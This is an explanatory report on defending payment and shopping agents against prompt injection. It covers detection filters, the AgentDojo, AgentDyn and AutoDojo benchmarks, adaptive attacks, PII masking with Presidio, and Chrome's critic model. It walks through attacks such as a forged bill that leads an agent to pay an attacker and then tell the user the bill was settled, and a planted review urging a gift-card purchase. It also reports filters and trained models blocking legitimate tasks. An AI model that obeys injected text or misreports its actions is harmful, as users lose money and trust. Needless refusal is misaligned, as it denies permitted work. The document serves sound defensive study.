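If one result in 1,000 is an injection, a filter that catches 68.2% of injections would need a false positive rate of about 0.07%, a fiftieth of the probe's rate, for half of its alarms to be real.

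### What to do with flagged text

The simplest response to an alarm is to block the tool result. With the probe, the agent would lose 350 legitimate results and still read three injected ones. If the results were invoices, 350 suppliers would wait for their money. Some would wait again the next month, because a supplier's invoices reuse wording and would tend to get the same score.

Masking removes only the suspicious passage, so the agent can often continue. PromptArmor suits this because it picks out particular words. Prompt Guard 2 scores a whole segment at once, and a short invoice may be a single segment, so masking it would be the same as blocking it. Masking can also remove something the agent needs, such as an account number. The agent should then stop and ask, but it might take a number from somewhere else.

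Human review avoids both problems but takes time. At three minutes each, reviewing the probe's 357 alarms would take about 18 hours. At $50 an hour, the company would spend about $900 to find seven injections. That would be worthwhile if each injection would have diverted a payment the size of Harlow's $1,840, but not if each payment were $3, like the one on the site Zscaler found. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully when 51 of every 52 alarms are false.

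An operator can reduce the review load by setting two thresholds, so that the filter blocks text with very high scores and sends only text with intermediate scores to a person. Akinrele and Gowda discuss this kind of deferral to a person or a more expensive model. A second filter can also help considerably if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the operator acted only when both filters flagged a result, two filters as good as the probe, with independent errors, would raise about 12 false alarms instead of 350, but they would catch fewer than five of the 10 injections. Filters trained on similar data are also unlikely to have independent errors.

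### Whether the injection would have worked

Some of the injections a filter catches would have done no harm, because the agent's model would have ignored them. An operator with too many alarms would prefer to hear about the ones the model would have followed. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a study from the security company Operant AI, examines which internal signals distinguish the two kinds.

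They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and sorted them by whether the model's response carried out the attacker's instruction. Attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. They computed AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks, comparing each group with the same 1,000 harmless texts.

| Signal | What it looks for | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
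|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Signs that the model has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | Outside text registering as privileged instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the model's activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
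| PIShield | Differences between clean and injected input | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens responded more strongly to attacks that failed than to those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a clear internal trace and is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves a fainter trace and influences the model more. Attention Tracker measures something closer to that influence, because the model has to attend to an invoice's text when forming its response in order to carry out an instruction in it. The role-confusion signal adapts the method of Ye and colleagues, who also found that attacks succeed more often when the signal is strong.

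Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which one probe separated injected from clean text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.707 at predicting which injections would succeed. A probe trained to predict success scored 0.953.

Attention Tracker might raise more false alarms on honest payments than on honest summaries, because an agent has to draw heavily on even an honest invoice to pay it. Most of Gupta and Tembey's example tasks ask the model to summarize or analyze a document. They also set no threshold, so an AUROC of 0.949 doesn't show how many attacks the signal would catch at a false positive rate a company could accept. They adapted the five methods to a common format, tested only two fairly small models, and caution that differences in wording or length between successful and failed attacks may account for part of the pattern.

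## Filters tested inside working agents: AgentDyn and AutoDojo

To measure how many bad payments a filter prevents and how much legitimate work it blocks, researchers install it in a complete agent, plant attacks in the data the agent reads, and check what the agent has done by the end of the task. The filter's detection rate alone shows neither. Most of these tests build on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulation with 97 user tasks in four settings, one of which is a bank.

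### AgentDojo's simulated bank

The bank has 11 tools, 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a text file. One attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases, each of which runs as follows.

1. The software creates the bank's data, including past transactions and the user's files. Some of the text that an outsider could have written contains a placeholder.
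2. The software puts an injection with the attacker's goal into the placeholder. Each task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the testers can pick a placeholder that the agent will actually read.
3. The agent receives the user's request and works until it finishes. If the testers have installed a filter, it examines each tool result along the way.
4. Ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and compares the bank's data before and after. One function decides whether the agent completed the user's task, and another decides whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

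Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They measured utility with and without attacks.

In 2024, even the best models completed less than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate injection detector reduced the success rate to 8%. Later defenses did much better, and some brought the rate close to zero with almost no loss of utility.

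### Why those scores flattered filters

Most later studies used the attack that comes with AgentDojo, a generic message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Only the attacker's task changes from case to case, so a filter can get a perfect score by recognizing the wording around it. Debenedetti and colleagues had warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any particular attack, and they intended AgentDojo as a framework to which other researchers would add attacks adapted to each defense.

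AgentDojo's tasks were also easy for filters. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentDojo's files and web pages rarely contain instructions that help the user. A filter can therefore delete every instruction it finds there with almost no effect on the user's task. In real use, most instructions in third-party text are harmless, and many are necessary. For example, a customer may need to follow an invoice's instruction to quote a reference number, or a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

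Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. For the others, such as paying the bill in the file, an agent can work out the whole sequence of tool calls from the user's request.

### AgentDyn: filters that stop the work

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to remove these advantages. It has 60 open-ended tasks, 20 each in shopping, software development on GitHub, and daily life. Combined with 28 attacker goals, they give 560 test cases. Every task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must follow to finish. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and typically involve three applications, such as a shop, an email account and a bank. Injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly put them, such as a web page's advertising banner.

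The researchers tested ten defenses, including three filters covered earlier: Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI and PIGuard. The filters gave these results with GPT-4o as the agent's model.

| Filter | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

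ProtectAI stopped nearly every attack, but the GPT-4o agent using it completed none of the 60 tasks, even with no attack present. With PIGuard, the agent completed six. When Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o, the agent still completed only one task with ProtectAI and seven with PIGuard. A filter can lower the attack success rate by keeping the agent from doing anything, so a low rate means little unless utility stays high.

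For example, when a user asks an agent to buy something, the checkout page may have a notice to log in first. The notice is an instruction from outside, so a filter that looks for such instructions can mistake it for an injection. If the filter removes it, the agent doesn't learn why the purchase won't go through, and the task fails. The notice is probably genuine if it appears in the shop's own login box but suspicious if the same words appear in a customer review, and a filter that scores only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

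Long tasks make the problem worse because the agent has to complete every step. In the PromptArmor test described earlier, ProtectAI wrongly flagged 28.4% of clean tool results. If losing any one result ends a task, and the errors are independent, an agent with that filter would finish a seven-step task about 10% of the time (0.716^7). With a 1% false positive rate, it would finish 93% of the time. AgentDyn's helpful instructions probably push the error rate above 28.4%, which would explain why the agent finished almost no tasks.

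Prompt Guard 2 had the opposite weakness. It flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, so it did not flag legitimate pages, and its 60% utility without attacks is only four tasks above the result with no filter. Under attack, utility fell to 20.8%, because in this setup the software discarded the whole tool result whenever the filter detected an injection, including the information the agent needed. For every 100 attacked tasks, about 11 fewer attacks succeeded with the filter than without it, and about 35 fewer tasks were completed.

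That may be acceptable for a poisoned invoice, provided the agent reports the problem and a person looks at it. It is less acceptable on a shop's website, where someone could stop every customer's agent from buying by planting an obvious injection in a review.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it tested Prompt Guard 2 with a newer model, Google's small open Gemma-4-12B. In AgentDojo, the filter reduced attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but utility under attack fell from 64.0% to 42.9%. In AgentDyn, attack success fell from 53.4% to 37.9%, and utility under attack fell from 55.5% to 34.1%.

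AgentDyn is better evidence about the legitimate work that filters block than about the attacks they let through. Li and two of the other researchers helped develop PIGuard, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But they told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. If a payment agent needed approval for each purchase, the user would have a chance to stop some of these attacks. The attacks were also the fixed kind used in AgentDojo, which Li and colleagues acknowledge are weak against the newest models.

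### AutoDojo: attacks that adapt to the filter

In an adaptive attack, an attacker who fails with one wording tries another. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses and raised attack success rates from near zero to over 90% against most of them. Their attackers had full knowledge of each defense and help from human experts, so these rates may overstate what an ordinary criminal could achieve.

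*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker. Its software automatically adapts injections to a defended agent over six rounds. The software has no information about which defense the agent has or exactly what the user will ask. Its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded, which a real attacker could learn by counting the payments that arrived.

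The researchers ran it on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) tasks. These are the results for filters on a GPT-4o-mini agent. DataFilter, which the earlier tests did not include, is a language model trained to remove any injected instructions from each tool result.

| Filter | Banking: fixed attacks | Banking: adapted attacks | Banking: utility | All tasks: fixed attacks | All tasks: adapted attacks | All tasks: utility |
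|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 67.4% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.9% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | 22.2% | 40.3% | 56.3% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| ProtectAI | 5.6% | 22.2% | 50.0% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The banking result is more alarming, because adapted attacks succeeded in 81 of the 144 cases (56%), not far below the rate with no filter. The agent completed nine of the 16 banking tasks with or without PIGuard, so a bank that ran only the standard test with fixed attacks would have concluded that the filter stopped every attack without reducing the agent's utility.

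Adapted attacks did slightly worse than fixed ones against some weak defenses. Ma and colleagues required each adapted injection to be new, and subtler text can work less well against an agent that obeys blunt commands. A real attacker would keep whichever attack worked best. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences in the table may be chance, but a jump from zero to 81 cases is too large to be chance.

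The filter's developers could train it on the new injections, but the attacker could then adapt again. Ma and colleagues doubt that any defense that judges text can hold up, because the attacker can always adapt to its latest version. The adaptation was also quick. In a separate comparison, PIGuard let 26.0% of attacks succeed after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve.

A filter can weaken even the attacks it fails to catch. When the researchers also gave the attack software PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, attack success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The software had concentrated on getting past the filter and produced text that the agent was less likely to follow.

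PIGuard did not harm utility in banking, but it did elsewhere. In the travel tasks, utility fell from 65% to 25%. This may be because transaction records and bills are short and contain few sentences for a filter to misread, whereas travel tasks involve reading long reviews and descriptions. A company's results would depend on which kind of text its agent reads.

Ma and colleagues removed only the sentences that a filter flagged, which should do less damage than discarding the whole tool result. In their tests on AgentDyn's tasks, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% without a filter, 25.0% with PIGuard and only 1.7% with ProtectAI, which flags so much that deleting only the flagged sentences still removes too much.

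### Why loosely worded requests are riskier

Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves for outside text to decide.

| What the request specifies | Example | No filter, fixed attacks | PIGuard, adapted attacks | ProtectAI, adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its details | Change my address to the one I give here | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% |
| The action, but not all its details | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 31.1% | 18.5% |
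| Neither | Do everything on my to-do list | 87.5% | 54.2% | 45.8% |

Paying a bill belongs in the middle row, because the user decides that the agent should pay and the file supplies the payee and the amount. Ma and colleagues followed one such case on the GPT-4o-mini agent with PIGuard installed. The fixed attack put an explicit command into the bill. PIGuard removed the command, and the attack failed. The adapted version had no sentence that read as a command and looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's payment details, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill.

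As with the forged Harlow Paper invoice, false data was enough for the attack to succeed. The office manager could reduce the risk by asking the agent to pay Harlow Paper $1,840.00 to the account already on file, so the invoice would not determine where the money goes. But an agent is little help if the manager has to type out every payee and amount, and the requests that save the most work, such as asking it to deal with all the bills in an inbox, leave the most details unspecified.

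The evidence for the bottom row is thin, covering only four tasks, one of them in banking, and 24 test cases. AgentDyn's shopping and GitHub tasks showed a similar pattern, but its daily-life tasks did not. In those tasks, the agents read much the same material whatever the request, and attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time in all three categories. The amount of outside text an agent reads may therefore matter as much as the wording of the request.

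Defenses that restrict the agent's tool calls did not show this weakness. In banking, two defenses that trace the source of each payment detail let no fixed or adapted attack succeed on the GPT-4o-mini agent, although Ma and other AutoDojo researchers developed one of them.

### How well current models resist without a filter

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o date from 2024, and newer models resist injection much better on their own. Li and colleagues reported mainly on older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attack texts.

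Ma and colleagues also tested some newer models. Without a filter, adapted attacks succeeded in 8.7% of cases on GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding PIGuard to Haiku reduced attack success to 0.8%, but the agent completed only 27 of the 57 user tasks, down from 40. Losing a third of the completed tasks to stop one more attack in a hundred would rarely make sense unless the attacks were very damaging. In banking, PIGuard again did not reduce Haiku's utility, but it had little to prevent, since only three of 144 attacks succeeded without it and one succeeded with it.

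Training can produce this resistance directly. Dhouib and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B to behave the same way on injected text as on the clean version. Attack success in AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to about 1%, and utility under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%. Prompt Guard 2 had lowered both attack success and utility on the same model. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, was equally effective against attacks but reduced the model's utility on AgentDyn from 61.7% to 45.6% with no attack present. Models trained with it sometimes stopped when a tool result contained an instruction they needed to follow, such as entering a verification code. Trained models, like filters, can therefore be too cautious. All of these attacks were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well the trained models would resist an attacker who adapts.

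A Google DeepMind study from November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues), tested that on some of the strongest current models. It used 16 cooperating AI agents to attack the models in 100 simulated scenarios. In each scenario the attackers could query the target model up to 320 times, and the model failed if any one attempt succeeded. The researchers switched off the filters that Google normally runs around its Gemini models, so the results measure the models' own resistance.

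Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model tested. It resisted attack in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 queries and in 66% at the largest query budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%, respectively. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted in 5% or fewer at 150 queries and in 1% at the largest budget.

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries when the attackers used older Gemini Flash models, and its score fell to 87% only when they used Gemini 4 Argon itself. A model's resistance could therefore decline after release, even if the model itself doesn't change, as better attackers become available.

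These figures don't directly measure the risk from one invoice. The attackers got hundreds of tries and could see how the target responded. A criminal who sent Harlow's customer 150 strange invoices would attract attention. But the criminal might practice on a separate account with the same commercial product and send only the version that worked.

The attacker's goals also differed from payment fraud. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor. They wanted to test whether a model follows outside instructions, and a model may refuse an obviously criminal instruction only because it is criminal. A payment to the wrong account may be harder to resist than the actions in this test, because it is related to the user's request and not obviously criminal.

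Few published figures compare the same model with and without its external safeguards. Anthropic included such a comparison in its February 2026 system card, a report on a model's tests, for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reported that when the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had broken through in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

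Changing the model made a bigger difference. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in the same kind of test, a single attempt succeeded 0.43% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. This is about a fortieth of the rate for Opus 4.6. On another benchmark, attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100 attempts. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 5 was more robust to prompt injection than Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and web browsing.

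For a company whose agent pays invoices, switching from an older model to one that resists injections would probably prevent more of them than adding any of the filters in these tests, and it wouldn't block legitimate work as the filters do. Neither change would stop a forged invoice that contains false data but no injected instructions.

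## Keeping card and account data away from the model: Microsoft Presidio

Invoices and customer emails with no hidden instructions can still contain data that the model shouldn't read, such as bank account and card numbers. Once such a number enters the model's context, the company may store it in a prompt log or send it to the outside provider that runs the model, and the model may repeat it to the wrong person. A successful injection can also make the model reveal any of these numbers, but only if they are in its context.

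The PCI Security Standards Council, the card industry's standards body, says in its September 2025 guidance, *AI Principles*, that AI systems must meet PCI DSS, the same data-security standard that applies to other software that handles card data. Requirement 3 of the standard covers stored card data, and Requirement 4 covers card data in transmission. The Council advises companies not to trust an AI system with "unprotected sensitive data", because such systems have revealed it both unprompted and in response to malicious prompts. It also recommends logging prompts where possible, so a card number in a prompt is likely to be stored.

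The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers names and addresses as well. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and Article 28 requires a contract with any outside firm that processes the data on a company's behalf. Stantchev (2026) argues in *Hardening x402* that agents' payments can breach both articles when the payment descriptions include personal details and go to servers not covered by such a contract.

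If the task doesn't need a field, the company can leave it out, as bunq could with transfer descriptions. If the agent needs the text around a number, a filter can remove just the number.

### How Presidio finds and replaces data

Presidio is an open-source filter of this kind, originally developed by Microsoft. One part of the software finds sensitive data (Microsoft, *Presidio Analyzer*), and another replaces it. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that its teams have used Presidio alongside language models at companies with strict data-sharing controls, but warns that it isn't foolproof.

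Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund Maria Keller at GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. I paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111." Presidio processes the message as follows.

1. Regular expressions look for strings of the right shape, such as 16 digits with or without spaces.
2. For some types of number, code then runs a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine numbers pass. A card number that passes gets the highest score, 1.0, and the code drops one that fails.
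3. Nearby context words, such as "card" or "account", can raise the score of a weaker match. They matter most for loosely defined identifiers. The Presidio FAQ gives the example of a driver's license number, which could be any nine-digit number.
4. A language-processing model, by default one from the spaCy library, looks for names and places. It relies on the surrounding sentence as well as the words themselves.
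5. Each finding now has a type, a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards findings below a threshold that the operator chooses. The scores are rules of thumb and not true probabilities, as Stantchev points out.
6. The second part of Presidio replaces what remains.

By default, the model would receive: "Please refund `<PERSON>` at `<IBAN_CODE>`. I paid with card `<CREDIT_CARD>`." Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* documentation lists other options.

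| Method | What the model sees in place of the card number | Can the company recover the number from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | `<CREDIT_CARD>` | No |
| Redact | Nothing | No |
| Mask | `************1111` | No |
| Hash | A fixed-length code computed from the number | Only by guessing numbers and hashing them |
| Encrypt | A scrambled string | Yes, with the key |

Presidio adds little delay. *Redacting Personal Data*, a November 2026 comparison of four filters on text from resumes, found that a fast hybrid of patterns and a spaCy model took about 13 milliseconds and Presidio took 2.8 times as long, or roughly 36 milliseconds. The call to the language model took about nine seconds.

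### Two checksums worked by hand

Payment cards use the Luhn test. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which developers use to test payment software, passes it.

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. In this number, that changes the 4 to 8 and seven of the 1s to 2s. The other eight 1s stay the same.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. There are none here.
3. Add all the digits: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
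4. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10, which 30 is.

If the last digit were 2, the sum would be 31 and the number would fail. Any single wrong digit makes a valid number fail.

The test removes most false matches because only one of the ten possible final digits passes for any given set of preceding digits. If a company's invoices contain 10,000 16-digit order numbers, a pattern that matches any 16 digits would flag all of them. The Luhn test would leave about 1,000. Card numbers must also begin with digits assigned to a card brand, such as 4 for Visa, and a pattern that requires this would remove many more.

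International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter test. An IBAN starts with a two-letter country code and two check digits, followed by the country's own account details. Rosetta Code's *IBAN* page gives a fictitious example, GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32.

1. Move the first four characters to the end: WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 GB82.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. Here W = 32, E = 14, S = 28, T = 29, G = 16 and B = 11, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
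3. Divide by 97. The IBAN passes if the remainder is 1.

The division is easier in pieces. Each remainder goes in front of the next group of digits.

| Next digits | Number to divide by 97 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 321428291 | 321428291 | 70 |
| 2345698 | 702345698 | 29 |
| 7654321 | 297654321 | 24 |
| 61182 | 2461182 | 1 |

Only about one random string in 97 passes, so 10,000 reference numbers that happened to look like IBANs would leave about 100 false matches.

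A number can pass a checksum without being a card or account number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give the example of a message that gives 4111 1111 1111 1111 as an order number. Their detector relies on context and should not flag the number, whereas Presidio would score it 1.0 regardless of the surrounding words.

The opposite error, missing a real card number, is more serious. If a customer mistypes one digit, the number fails Presidio's checksum, so Presidio drops the match and the model receives the 15 correct digits. Hsu and Berlin therefore trained their detector to flag any number that the text presents as a card number, and they leave the checksum to software that runs afterward.

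Many identifiers have no checksum. US bank account numbers, for example, don't share one, so Presidio would depend on a loose pattern and context words to detect the account number on the Harlow Paper invoice. Names and addresses have no check digits or fixed format. The software has to infer from context whether "Harlow" means a surname, an English town or part of the supplier's name.

### How much the detectors miss

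Tests of these detectors measure recall, the share of sensitive items they detect, and precision, the share of flagged items that are sensitive.

Stantchev tested Presidio on 2,000 synthetic sets of payment details for x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online resources. Presidio found every card number, IBAN, US Social Security number and email address without a false match. It found only 55.1% of names, with a precision of 89.4%. Many of the names appeared in web addresses such as `/records/john-smith/summary`, which lack the capital letters and sentence structure that the name model relies on. Changing the score threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 made almost no difference.

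The perfect result for cards comes from only 28 card numbers, all written as plain runs of 16 digits. Even with no misses in 28, the true miss rate could be around 10%.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) generated 100 tidy examples and 560 with typos, slang, abbreviations or missing punctuation. They tested Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list personal data, on both sets. Presidio's recall for card numbers fell from 90% on tidy text to 70% on messy text, because unusual spacing kept its patterns from matching. Qwen's fell from 100% to 54.3%, mostly because it labelled card numbers as Social Security numbers. These errors count as misses in the test, but a filter that masks both types would still hide the card numbers.

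Presidio can also mistake harmless numbers for personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that about three in four of Presidio's findings in tutoring conversations were wrong. Invoices contain many quantities, prices and reference numbers, so they may cause similar errors.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a newer detector built from a language model. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers trained a model to generate text, then replaced its output layer so that it labels each token as part of a name, an account number or one of six other categories, or as none of them. The resulting model uses the words on both sides of a token and labels the whole text in one pass. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a company can use it without sending the text to anyone.

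On a large synthetic benchmark, the filter had 94.0% precision and 98.0% recall. In a separate test, it found every account number when a phrase identifying the number came just before it, 91.6% when the phrase came afterwards, and 79.7% when there was no such phrase. Presidio's checksum doesn't need the phrase, so a company could run both tools and mask whatever either one finds, although this would produce more false matches.

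De Bourcy and colleagues urge extra caution in financial work, and the results of Priyadarshini and Ghanem (2026) in *ASIRF* support this advice. Privacy Filter's recall was only 27.0% on their synthetic finance texts. Ministral-14B, a general language model, reached 80.1% when it looked up written definitions of sensitive financial data before searching each text, but only about half of what it flagged was correct. The comparison favored Ministral because its definitions included entries written for the test datasets, while Privacy Filter was limited to its eight fixed categories. A bank could also write definitions for its own data, although one model in the study took about five seconds per text.

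| Text | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details (Stantchev) | Patterns alone | 100% | 62.5% |
| Payment details (Stantchev) | Presidio | 97.2% | 83.4% |
| Messy everyday text (Zafar and Nowaczyk) | Presidio | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Messy everyday text (Zafar and Nowaczyk) | Qwen2.5-3B | 92.0% | 78.7% |
| Tutoring conversations (*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*) | Presidio | 25.4% | 74.7% |
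| Finance texts (Priyadarshini and Ghanem) | Privacy Filter | 67.6% | 27.0% |
| Finance texts (Priyadarshini and Ghanem) | Ministral-14B with definitions | 50.8% | 80.1% |

The rows for different texts aren't comparable, because each study decided for itself what counted as sensitive.

Larger models do better on difficult cases. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. But a company that calls these models through an outside provider must send that provider the data it wants to protect.

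### Paying an account the model can't see

The bank still needs the real account number, so the model gets a reversible token, a placeholder that trusted code can later exchange for the number. For the Harlow invoice, it would work like this.

1. The filter replaces the account number with `ACCOUNT_1` and stores the pair in a table that the model can't read.
2. The model reads the invoice and issues `send_payment(payee="Harlow Paper", account="ACCOUNT_1", amount=1840.00, currency="USD")`.
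3. Trusted code looks up `ACCOUNT_1` and puts the real number into the tool call.
4. The output check compares that number with the supplier file. If it matches, the program sends the payment.
5. The filter masks the bank's reply before the model reads it.

LangChain's *Reversible data anonymization with Microsoft Presidio* describes a component that stores this kind of table. Presidio's own encryption needs only a key instead of a table, but the model must copy the encrypted string exactly into the tool call. One encrypted name in Microsoft's documentation is 44 characters long. A short placeholder is easier to copy, and code can reject any placeholder that isn't in the table.

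The code should restore the number only in the account field of the payment tool. If it also restored it in outgoing emails, an injected instruction could have the model email `ACCOUNT_1` to the attacker, and the code would fill in the real number. The company must also guard the table as carefully as the original data. As ice-ice-bear's *OPENAI Privacy Filter Reversible* (2026) explains, the GDPR still treats data with recoverable tokens as personal data.

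The comparison in step 4 is still necessary, because a forged account number would become `ACCOUNT_1` too.

### When the model needs to know something about the number

By default, Presidio replaces every IBAN with the same label, `<IBAN_CODE>`, so if a supplier's letter gives an old IBAN and a new one, the model can't distinguish the account to pay from the old one. Numbered placeholders avoid this as long as the same account always gets the same placeholder. The code has to remove spaces before comparing numbers, or it will treat one account written with different spacing as two accounts.

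Other questions depend on the number itself. If company policy requires a second approval for payments abroad, the model needs to know the account's country, which the first two letters of an IBAN show. Given only `ACCOUNT_1`, it may guess or skip the rule. Code can read the country from the IBAN and add it to the placeholder, for example as `ACCOUNT_1 (UK account)`. For cards, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests giving the model a shortened number, or encrypting the number but keeping the opening digits readable so that they still identify the issuer. If a user asks for a refund to "the card ending in 1111", the model must be able to see the last four digits.

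Excessive masking can stop a payment. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio labelled ordinary numbers such as 6574 as dates. The same mistake on an invoice could hide the total, and even correct date detection could hide the due date. A company can switch off Presidio's date detection for invoices, but stopping the name model from masking a payee may be harder.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) proposes replacing real values with realistic false ones instead of placeholders. The software then puts the real values back in the model's answer. In a test with 1,124 queries, no real value reached the outside model, and the software replaced every false value in the answers with the real one. Realistic values keep sentences natural, but they are riskier for payments. If the restoring step failed, a bank would reject `ACCOUNT_1`, whereas a realistic false account number could belong to somebody. A false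 IBAN from another country would also lead the model to the wrong answer about the second approval.

It remains unclear how often placeholders make a model's work worse, and *Redacting Personal Data* leaves the question to future research. A company can measure the effect on its own agent by running the same invoices with and without masking and comparing the tool calls.

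## A second model that approves each action: Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In the AutoDojo test, a forged bill got past PIGuard because it looked like an ordinary bill. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that a defense should judge whether the agent's next action fits the user's task, instead of whether incoming text looks like an attack.

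Google built this kind of check for the agent in its Chrome browser, which can click, type and move between websites on a user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 8 December 2025) describes the design. One model, the planner, reads web pages and proposes each action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only metadata describing the proposed action, not the content of the pages. Google built both models with Gemini.

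### One purchase, step by step

Parker illustrates the design with a T-shirt purchase. Suppose a user asks for a blue T-shirt in medium for under $30, and someone has planted an instruction in the shop's customer reviews.

1. The planner reads the shop's page, finds a $24 shirt and proposes adding it to the cart.
2. The critic compares the description of that action with the user's request and approves it. Chrome clicks the button.
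3. The planner then reads the planted review, which tells it to add a $200 gift card, and proposes doing so.
4. The critic vetoes the action, because a gift card has nothing to do with the request. Chrome doesn't click.
5. The critic sends feedback to the planner, which makes a new plan and proposes going to the checkout. The critic approves.
6. At the payment page, the agent stops and asks the user to complete the purchase.

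If the planner had kept proposing the gift card and been vetoed each time, it could have returned control to the user. Parker doesn't specify how many vetoes that takes or whether ordinary code forces the handover. Code would be safer, since the planner is the model that read the planted review.

A mistaken veto disrupts the task less than a false alarm from an input filter that discards the whole page, because the planner still has the page and can try another way to finish. The planner can also follow a legitimate notice to log in, the kind of instruction that filters removed in AgentDyn, as long as the critic approves logging in as part of shopping.

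### Keeping the critic away from untrusted text

The review's instruction never enters the critic's context, so it can't influence the critic directly. The attacker has to get the planner to propose an action whose description looks acceptable.

The strength of this protection depends on what the metadata contain. Parker doesn't list the fields, and says only that the critic sees no "unfiltered" untrustworthy web content. An attacker would have little room to insert sentences in the type of action or the site's address, but more in a button's label, because the site's owner wrote it, and in any text that the planner is about to type into a form.

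The design draws partly on the earlier dual-LLM pattern. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as one model that plans actions without seeing untrusted text and another that reads untrusted text but can't act. The planning model uses placeholders to refer to values on the page. Chrome's planner, by contrast, both reads the page and proposes actions, so it can adapt to whatever the page requires. But if an injection takes over the planner, the critic can only refuse the actions it proposes.

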